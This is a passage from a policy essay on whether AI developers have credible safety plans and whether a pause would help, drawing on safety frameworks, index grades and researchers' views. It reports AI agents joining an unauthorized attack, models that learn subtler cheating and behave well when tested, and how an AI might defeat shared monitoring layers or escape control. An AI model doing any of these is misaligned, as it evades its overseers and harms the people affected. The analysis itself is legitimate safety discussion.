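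This is one of the firmest promises to stop that any developer still makes, though OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The promise suggests that OpenAI had not worked out what would make a Critical system safe. Specifying safeguards is also a weaker requirement than showing that they work. The company's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and no written rule requires them to tell anyone outside the company if a model exceeds the level of risk OpenAI considers unacceptable.

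Google DeepMind has written the most about safety cases. Its safety team's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which the Future of Life Institute summarizes, proposes that developers defend against misaligned AI by training the model to behave well and by securing the surrounding system in case the training fails. Before deploying a model, they would make either an inability case, which argues that the model can't do the harm, or a control case, which argues that people would catch it. The first two rows of the table above show these cases. But the paper covers AI that performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which superintelligence would far exceed. It is also a safety team's research agenda, so it doesn't commit the company to anything.

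DeepMind's commitments are in its Frontier Safety Framework, last updated to version 3.1 in April 2026. DeepMind now treats the ability to do AI research as a misalignment risk, with a threshold that signals a danger of severe harm. A lower threshold, for models that can act stealthily and understand their own situation, serves as an early warning. But DeepMind has gradually dropped its promise to pause. In the first version, it said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if it lacked the necessary safeguards. In the second, it said only that its response might involve doing so, and the third and later versions contain no such commitment.

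Other companies have done something similar. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 because of what competitors might do. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, although readers could easily get the impression that it was binding itself.

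Karnofsky is right that Anthropic did not break a promise never to change its mind. But because companies can revise their frameworks, the frameworks are weaker evidence of what a company will do. A framework matters most when following it would seriously hurt the company, which is also when its leaders have the strongest reason to revise it. Outsiders should therefore give a company little credit for a safeguard it can remove by publishing a new version of its framework.

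### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known outside assessment of these efforts. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected published documents and other public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, including current harms and whistleblower protection, and the institute averaged their grades in each area.

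Two of the areas are directly relevant to premise 3. Under "safety frameworks", the experts judged how well a company identifies, measures and manages risks. Under "existential safety", they judged how well it has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
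| Meta | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The better grades for frameworks make sense because a developer can have rules without having a plan. Anthropic has fairly detailed rules about what it will do at each threshold, but the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping AI at or beyond the human level aligned or under control. These three did better than the rest because of their safety research and their support for outside researchers, which also count toward the existential safety grade. A D+ is therefore closer to partial credit for work that might one day lead to a plan than to a low mark for a weak plan.

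The institute's high standard calls for a detailed agenda that is "highly likely" to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon, proof that the company could detect misaligned systems and stop them from escaping, and clear criteria for halting development. The institute also wants companies to explain how they would prevent extreme concentrations of power and share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. A safety plan could be credible in the sense premise 3 requires without a policy on unemployment, but none of the nine companies meets even the first three requirements.

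The grades call for caution, partly because a more optimistic panel would probably have given higher ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk and that several of its graders, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. On the institute's summary page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible plans "scandalous". The graders could also weigh the evidence however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a D+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions.

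The finding that no strategy exists depends much less on who the graders are, because anyone can check the companies' documents for one. People inside the companies, including Hubinger, confirm it. Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer and is "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. OpenAI competes with the other labs and would gain from reporting that its own plan was ready.

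A company might also have a good plan that it has not published. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk. An outsider who read such a plan in confidence could find it convincing, but until that happens, the public has no reason to rely on it.

Mistral, the French developer that came last overall, told Axios that the index penalizes companies for letting anyone download their models. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models prevents a few companies from deciding in secret what is safe. This defense is reasonable for present models, but it would not work for a system capable of escaping human control, because one careless customer could cause the catastrophe and Mistral could not recall the copies.

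Some reviewers went further and rejected the companies' main research methods. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Taken literally, that is too strong, because a company that detects a dangerous aim during training can stop the training. Detection fails to prevent harm when it comes too late, when nobody acts on it, or when training the fault away teaches the model to conceal it. Another reviewer noted that a perfectly obedient model could still help its user attack a computer system, so alignment alone wouldn't make AI safe. That is true, but solving alignment would solve the problem that most worries Hubinger.

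### Careful practice and correction

Amodei's answer to the demand for a complete plan is that safety comes from many good decisions along the way. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices developers and societies make, and that although nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage, calls this view the operational excellence theory of alignment. OpenAI holds a similar view. It no longer expects a single moment when AI becomes transformative, and it wants to learn from each system as it releases more powerful ones.

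Many technologies became safe in this way. In aviation, investigators worked out what had caused each crash, and engineers and regulators made changes. They did not start with a theory that ruled out crashes. AI developers have also corrected mistakes. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and it began tracking such gaps. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

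But people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course. After a plane crash, investigators can recover the wreckage and airlines can ground similar planes. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might be unable to correct the training method that produced it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that Anthropic can build far more capable AI safely and would realize in time if it couldn't.

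A developer can reply that the first serious error need not be fatal. If capabilities grow in small steps, each new model will be only slightly more dangerous than one people have already learned to manage, and its failures should be small enough to recover from. The July incident is consistent with this argument, since the agents did real damage but nobody lost control permanently.

This is the most plausible version of the developers' answer, but it depends on small steps and visible failures, and neither is certain. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with enough safety margin to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model, but a year later the company reported that it couldn't make such predictions confidently with its techniques. Automated research would also shorten the time between models. If models learn to behave well whenever they suspect they are being tested, developers may see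 fewer failures just as the danger grows, and conclude that their methods are working.

Robinson thinks AI companies don't operate carefully enough even by their own theory. AFP reports that he blames their recent series of mistakes on putting speed and flexibility first, which he considers unsuitable for raising an artificial mind that may become smarter than people. He wants companies to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with detailed planning and backup safeguards, so that one human error can't cause a catastrophe.

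Backup safeguards help most when they fail independently. If each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous actions and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one action in 1,000. But if the same actions get past all three, they will still miss one in ten. A plane's main hydraulic system won't try to disable its backup, but a highly capable AI might look for a weakness that all the layers share, such as relying on the same AI model to read the logs. Robinson's proposal would make AI companies much less vulnerable to human error, but it would do less to protect them from a system trying to defeat its safeguards.

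Careful practice can be part of a credible plan if the developer says in advance what would show that it isn't working. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that AI can't be built safely, but an outsider can't tell whether he is keeping that promise without knowing what evidence would change his mind. An outsider could check a statement such as "we will stop if our monitors miss more than one planted attempt in 1,000, or if we find a model hiding its abilities."

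### Who should judge a plan?

Developers mostly judge themselves, though they say that others should do it. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. Pachocki wants frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory "safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Critics want much the same thing, so outside judgment is one of the few principles both sides agree on.

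Developers' current arrangements for outside review fall well short of this standard. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, a trust that appoints members of Anthropic's board has been able to request further reviews and must approve the choice of reviewers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay the people who test their models, which may make it harder for the testers to be blunt. If a model might sabotage its developer, outside testing should finish before staff use the model widely, but OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing only after its own staff had been doing so for some time.

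Mowshowitz supports compulsory audits of risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough. He has found the reports he has seen often enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies, which suggests that the companies wrote them honestly. He worries that a less honest company could satisfy any list of required contents without saying anything useful. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be a partial answer.

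Even honest judges would disagree about whether a plan is credible. It has to convince a competent outsider, but competent people's estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. LeCun might accept almost any plan, while Yudkowsky might reject every plan a company could carry out soon. Whoever chose the judges could therefore decide the result in advance, which is also the main weakness of the institute's panel.

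One remedy is to agree on the standard before anyone sees the plan. Aviation regulators do this by telling manufacturers how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be. The Future of Life Institute looked for a published numerical limit on the risk of losing control at all nine companies and found none. Without such a limit, two judges could agree that a plan leaves a 3% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether it passes. The limit would be a rough judgment rather than a measurement, but the company would have to say how much danger it is asking other people to accept.

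Another remedy is to rely less on the judges' general opinions about AI and more on whether the developer's argument withstands specific objections. A regulator could give a team of skeptics full access to the evidence and pay them to find ways the system could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The developer would have to answer each scenario or change its plan. Even if the skeptics were still worried at the end, the judges could assess particular objections and replies, which is easier than deciding whether LeCun or Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. This would not work once the system could outwit both the skeptics and the judges.

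### Can any developer meet the demand?

If a credible plan had to include a proven method of aligning superintelligence, no developer could meet the requirement soon, and a pause on those terms might never end. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalization soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He also describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and no one could honestly guarantee the outcome of such experiments.

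Premise 3 requires less than that. A developer could publish a plan in stages and make a safety case for each system before training it, updating the case as test results came in. It would say what evidence it needed before continuing, leave a wide margin for error, and give an outside body the power to stop it. The developer wouldn't have to know today how to align superintelligence, but it would have to convince outsiders that it would stop before training a system that nobody could evaluate. Pachocki proposes something similar, writing that researchers should "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs".

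A plan like this could pass even if its last step were to stop development until someone solves the problem. Developers could supply several of the missing parts without any scientific breakthrough. They could set numerical limits on risk, submit to independent judges and restore their commitments to stop. A well-funded company could probably do this in about a year. Deciding where to stop is harder, because developers can't reliably tell how close a model is to a dangerous threshold. They could make up for this by stopping early, but they would then give up some systems that would have been safe.

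So demanding a credible plan need not permanently ban more capable AI, though it could permanently ban superintelligence if nobody ever finds a way to show that it is safe. People who accept premise 2 will see nothing wrong with that, just as a regulator would never approve a drug whose makers could not show it was safe. People who care mainly about those now alive have a stronger reason to object, because many people alive today would die waiting for developers to meet an impossible standard.

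A staged plan also faces a difficulty if Pachocki is right that researchers need more powerful AI to understand how AI generalizes. They might reach the last stage at which they can still vouch for their systems and find that they need tools only a later stage would provide.

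## Would a pause produce the missing safety work?

Amodei recalls in his September 2026 essay that whenever somebody proposed a pause, the question was what you would do with the extra time. Premise 4 depends partly on the answer. A halt in training would give safety researchers months or years, but they would still need good ideas, suitable models to study and a reason to hurry.

### Why a pause looked pointless in 2023

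Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of that time would have taught researchers little about alignment. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Today's models can do all of this, and he calls them an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and they used that time to advance alignment.

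He is probably right about the research. In 2023, nobody could have studied hundreds of agents joining an unauthorized attack, because no model could have carried one out. But labs could have written the shared safety protocols that the 2023 letter asked for, since writing them doesn't require a model that can deceive anyone.

Amodei argues for pacing AI development rather than halting it. In November, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. None of these reasons implies that researchers would waste the extra time, and he agrees with pause advocates that it would help.

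He doesn't explain why he thinks a year or two would be enough. The slowdown would also have to start soon, because he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than those in the Hugging Face incident, but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei wants to use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more concrete list from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%. Thomas wants far better interpretability, much stronger controls on AI systems, a better science of how AI behavior develops,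 and detailed investigations of individual incidents. He would give independent auditors plenty of practice and put a lot of AI labor into ambitious alignment projects. He would also prepare for engineered plagues, which would be worth doing even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Researchers could do most of this work with the models they already have.

| Work | Can people do it with present models? | What more capable models would add |
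|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and research secrets from theft | Yes | Help with finding security flaws |
| Independent audits | Yes | Little |
| Investigating incidents | Yes | New kinds of incident |
| Interpretability | Yes | Evidence about whether the tools still work |
| Monitoring and control | Mostly | Stronger opponents to test the monitors against |
| A theory of how AI generalizes | Partly | New cases to test it on, and better AI assistants |
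| Direct proof that a method works on superintelligence | No | The test itself, which could be fatal |

For the first three rows, developers mainly lack staff time and attention. With six months instead of six days, the outside investigators of the July incident could have read far more of the transcripts themselves and tested what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Fixing the kind of mistakes OpenAI made before the incident also doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

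The last row is a problem for a pause of any length, since researchers can't test their methods on a superintelligence that nobody has built. They can at least test how well their methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. Developers have stored several generations of models, so a team could develop a technique using only models from 2024, predict how the models of 2026 would behave, and check the prediction. If such predictions usually failed, researchers would have a strong reason not to trust the same technique on the next generation.

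Researchers have already learned from present models that some obvious fixes don't work. According to the summary introducing Christiano's November 2026 Hinton Lectures, when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano thinks better graders and fewer opportunities for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Patel (2026) reports in his podcast interview *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

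Developers can improve their odds by combining safety methods. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working, and their chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. The chances are probably not independent, since a model that can fool one method may well fool the others. Developers would also need to know which method had worked. But a year spent finding out which methods fail together would be useful even if nobody invented a new one.

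### Could AI do the research?

Developers that stopped training could use their existing models, and a lot of spare computing power, for safety research. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers automated alignment research very important for this reason in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the AI they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity, and that automated researchers could shorten that time.

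Without a pause, AI speeds up both safety and capabilities research. If it makes both five times as fast, safety researchers are no better off, because they have a fifth of the time to do their work. During a pause, only safety work would speed up, and a year could produce what would otherwise take five. Automation therefore makes each month of a pause more valuable, though people sometimes assume it makes a pause unnecessary.

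It is hard to say how much AI would speed up safety research. In his second lecture, Christiano said that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Mathematicians can check a proof, which makes their field unusually suitable for automation. Christiano also expects large gains in machine learning, though he calls it messier and more limited by computing power. Alignment research involves both fields. His organization, the Alignment Research Center, is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely, and AI that is good at mathematics might help with that quite soon. AI would help much less where nobody can define a good answer exactly, because a model that has learned to please its graders could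 produce safety research that only looks convincing.

Lifland doesn't think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, a plan he calls "nebulous." But Amodei claims only that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and premise 4 only requires a pause to help produce a credible plan, not to solve alignment.

People can still follow most of what present models do, which also gives these models an advantage over their successors as research assistants. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review other AI. So it is better to do work that people want to check themselves before then.

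### Would AI jump ahead when the pause ended?

AI researcher Nora Belrose, who took part in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the most detailed early case against a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she warned of a *hardware overhang*. If governments stop companies from training larger models but chipmakers keep improving their chips, companies can use all the improvements at once when the pause ends. Capabilities then jump instead of growing in steps that people can adapt to. She extrapolated from the trend between 2006 and 2021, when the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

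By her own formula, though, chips would become only about 1.3 times better value during a one-year pause, and about 1.7 times during a two-year pause, so her objection applies mainly to long pauses. The number of chips matters too, and it may grow much faster than their value for money. Samuel Hammond, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wrote in summer 2026 that orders of magnitude more computing power was under construction or about to come online. Companies would probably build fewer data centers if they couldn't train larger models in them, but they would finish many of those they had already started.

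Governments could prevent the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Suppose companies normally make their largest training run four times as large each year. After a two-year pause, they might be able to make it 16 times as large immediately. If the limit instead rose fourfold a year from where it had stopped, training runs would grow at the old rate, two years behind schedule. Belrose replied that even with a gradual release, the hardware that companies could legally use would improve faster than without a pause. That is true only if the limit eventually catches up with the old trend. Her more practical objection, that politicians who had imposed a pause might lift it suddenly or haphazardly, is harder to answer.

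Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky warned that a campaign for a pause might lead to a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms, their hardware and what they do to a model after its main training. Christiano wants to avoid this by pausing algorithmic progress too. That would be more effective than only limiting training runs, but harder to enforce because researchers can come up with new ideas without using a data center.

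The overhang objection has also become weaker since 2023, because AI capabilities may soon jump even without a pause. Belrose compared a pause followed by a sudden jump with steady progress. Hammond expects that once companies fully automate AI research, their models will improve at least every 24 hours by as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, a step that used to take three to six months. He is extrapolating, and could be far off. But if he is even roughly right, there would be a jump without a pause too, and researchers would have had less time to prepare for it. The jump after a pause could still be faster, because it would start with more chips, so a pause in which nobody did useful safety work would probably make things worse.

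### Would safety research stall?

Researchers might also run out of things to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, Belrose wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas. Her examples were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had itself admitted failure, and Stuart Russell's work on machines that learn what people want by assisting them. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which false speculations become entrenched because nobody has the evidence to refute them.

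Her comparison is flawed because researchers before 2020 had no general models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep every existing model and lack only new ones. Even a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. A pause that started now would leave them with agents that hack, cheat and sometimes recognize tests, and nobody yet fully understands how these agents came to behave this way. Researchers are unlikely to run out of things to learn from them in two years, but they might in twenty, particularly if some problems appear only in more capable systems.

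Belrose was also more optimistic than most pause supporters about progress on alignment. She saw a great stride in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. She put the existential risk from alignment failure at 1% to 2%. A reader replied that such training might only teach a model to play a nicer character, and that the failure of one approach to alignment doesn't prove that others will succeed. She told other readers that the open question was whether good behavior in training would carry over to new situations, and that she thought the evidence strongly suggested it would.

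The Hugging Face incident counts against that prediction, because the values OpenAI had tried to teach its models did not stop the agents from joining the attack. It doesn't prove her wrong about superintelligence, but researchers now have a major failure of generalization that they can study without building anything new.

### Who would make developers use the time well?

In a race, a company needs at least some safety work to sell its products. During a pause it might lose investors, reassign its safety staff, or quietly prepare the next training run. It could easily wait out a pause of fixed length, such as the six months in the 2023 letter, and resume with no new safety work done.

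If the pause lasts until the company has a credible safety plan, the company loses money every month until its safety researchers succeed. That gives its leaders a much stronger reason to fund safety research than they have now. But they would be funding whatever convinced the people who decide when the pause ends, and a company under that much pressure might produce a plan that satisfies those judges without making its AI safe. The value of the pause therefore depends on how well the judges can recognize such a plan.

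A company that judges its own safety probably won't pause for long. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that in August 2026 OpenAI invoked the Critical threshold in its safety framework for a model called Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it didn't want an extended pause, and Sam Altman still meant to push for a release soon. OpenAI released Astra in September. If Pachocki is right about Astra's improved alignment, the company may have used the weeks well, but nobody outside the company decided whether they were enough.

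Governments could instead tell companies how to use the time. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has listed several ways to slow development, and Mowshowitz particularly likes two of them, requiring a safety case and making developers use a minimum share of their computing power for alignment and safety. He notes that it would be hard to define what counts toward that share. Companies could probably relabel a lot of ordinary product work as safety research.

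### Why Christiano would slow down now

Most people who take the danger seriously expect developers will have to slow down at some point. They disagree about whether developers should slow down now or save the slowdown for the most dangerous stage.

Christiano began his lectures by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He compares the risk to a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He stresses that this is a subjective opinion, not based on a model.

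He told Patel that superintelligence has perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if they go at full speed. These figures are fairly consistent, since half of one in three is about 17%.

Christiano argues for slowing now because it may be very hard to slow down later. If a developer built an extremely capable system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, spies might steal the system or the techniques behind it. The developer would then face a less cautious rival with the same technology, and could no longer safely wait. Christiano also doubts that companies and governments are good enough at assessing risk to notice when things are going wrong. He would therefore pause algorithmic progress until companies can protect their models and research secrets.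 Full protection might take a long time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz writes that it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on cloud computers around the world, though a company has at least some chance with a model it uses only internally.

Christiano, one of the field's most experienced forecasters, would slow down now partly because he says he has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. He cites evidence from Anthropic and the evaluator METR that the pace roughly doubled within 6 to 12 months. The leap in mathematics was for many people "an extremely alarming warning shot", and he asks what would happen if there were a similar leap in machine learning. Errors like his are a problem for anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment, because they need to know when that moment is.

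### The case for waiting

People who would rather pause later argue that a company can pause for only a limited time. One that leads its rivals by six months can stop for about six months before they catch up. On this view, it should save those months until it can study the real danger with help from far better AI, because each month will do the most good then. Bostrom's timing model supports a late pause for much the same reasons.

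An early pause could also discredit the idea of pausing. If nothing alarming happened, voters might conclude that the danger was imaginary and refuse to support another pause. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since many people who accepted the first lockdown opposed later ones. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He is more open to pacing, which would let governments speed up or slow down development as circumstances change, but he complains that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice.

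Waiting to pause is better than pausing now only if developers can stop when the time comes. Suppose a company can pause only once, for six months, and would get three times as much safety work done by waiting for better AI. It should wait only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of recognizing the right moment and stopping in time. Christiano's arguments about theft and weak oversight are reasons to think the chance is lower than it looks, as are the cases in which developers have weakened their promises to stop.

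An early pause may not rule out a later one. Companies that had already paused once would know how to secure their models, how to prove to outsiders that they had stopped, and what to do with the time, so they might find a second pause much easier. But the early pause needs to achieve something visible, such as security that passes an outside test. That should make a later pause more likely. Without a visible result, the sceptics may be right about the backlash.

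Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI too early or for too long. She compares them to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it and never start again. This is a fairly good reply to fears of a permanent ban. It works less well for someone already ill who would not outlive a twenty-year delay.

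### How long would it have to last?

The year or two that Amodei suggests is much longer than his company has offered. In November, Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei calls this a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it extremely inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely capable, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks, less than a quarter of a year.

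Häggström compares developers to people driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon. He first wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, but has since corrected this to 85. He thinks they have to stop the car. Slowing down would be enough if they could see far enough ahead to brake in time. Better tests and monitors are supposed to make that possible, but at present nobody can say how near the edge is.

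Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, but his colleague Kokotajlo doesn't want research to stop for all of that time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in a 2026 interview that he would avoid an explosion in capabilities and have AI research continue at a more regular pace, with companies publishing basically everything about how they train their models. Outside researchers could then look for faults that a company's staff had missed, which would make each year of a slowdown more productive.

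Yudkowsky and Soares think even this is too optimistic. Yudkowsky wrote in response to the 2023 letter that six months was far too little. Getting from the first AI research to the systems of that time had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making superintelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He and Soares expect it to be so hard because people have to succeed on the first attempt, with no chance to learn from a failure. A method that works on weaker systems might fail as soon as an AI can escape human control, and researchers don't understand AI well enough to know in advance whether it will. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect AI to solve the problem, because they think an AI capable of doing so would already be dangerous.

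The argument that a short pause can't guarantee success is persuasive, but the estimate of how many years the work would take is much less so. For long periods in the sixty years of AI research, researchers had little money and very slow computers, whereas they now have money and AI assistants. A team might now find in three years what would once have taken thirty. The problem might also take more than thirty years to solve, or have no solution.

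Even if a thirty-year pause completely removed a 10% risk, it would be about twice as long as the benefit to people alive today could justify. But Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and someone who agrees with him should readily accept a pause of that length.

A pause that long would also need powerful enforcement, as computing power got cheaper and more people could break the rules. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if an enforced global pause worked, which is why she opposed one even in principle. A critic replied that the risk depends on the design. A world body with its own army is very different from a treaty with inspections, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not produced a global dictatorship. That is a good reason to doubt her figure, but nuclear inspectors look for rare materials and large facilities.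 If a dangerous model could eventually run on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

Governments could start a pause without first settling whether alignment needs two years or thirty. They could plan for two years and see how far researchers get. If techniques developed on older models reliably predicted how newer ones behave, a short pause might be enough. If the predictions kept failing, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case for extending it to thirty years.

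## If one careful developer stops, do less careful ones take over?

A company that stopped for two years might learn a lot about alignment while its competitors built the dangerous system anyway. The displacement objection is the stronger claim that the pause would leave everyone in more danger than if the careful company had carried on. If that is true, premise 4 fails for any company that stops alone, and even people who accept the rest of the argument should want that company to keep going.

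### Why stopping could make things worse

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with the objection that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to add safeguards while the others continued without strong ones, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because it would have older models to study and less money for research.

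Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That concern doesn't depend on those states being careless, because a dictatorship with a superintelligence that did exactly what it was told could be a disaster.

He also thinks a careful company makes its competitors safer, a process he calls the *Race to the Top*. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its good practices attract researchers its competitors also want to hire. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He believes such effects could make the total risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

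The strongest form of the objection is that if a careful company stops frontier development, a less careful developer or a hostile government becomes more likely to build superintelligence first. On this view, the remaining companies also lose a competitor that was pushing them to behave better, and if AI does go wrong, one fewer company has advanced models of its own to defend against it.

All this is a prediction. Anthropic wrote that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

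### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. It says its old policy required it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. But in the October 2024 version, Anthropic already said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

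In February 2026, the company withdrew its commitment to pause. It told Business Insider that it did so because of increased competition and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that could roughly replace its research staff, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can already make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

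Neither promise applies to a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case that worries critics most. Both also require clear or strong evidence, so they don't apply when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too. Its current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it hasn't committed to a pause in those cases.

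Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The displacement objection tends to leave out this effect on others, including that a company that announces it won't stop alone gives its competitors one less reason to slow down.

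OpenAI has reserved a similar freedom to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said in April 2025 that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

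The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds fairly little danger. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds another chance for something to go wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive.

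### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. The model is simple enough to follow by hand.

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

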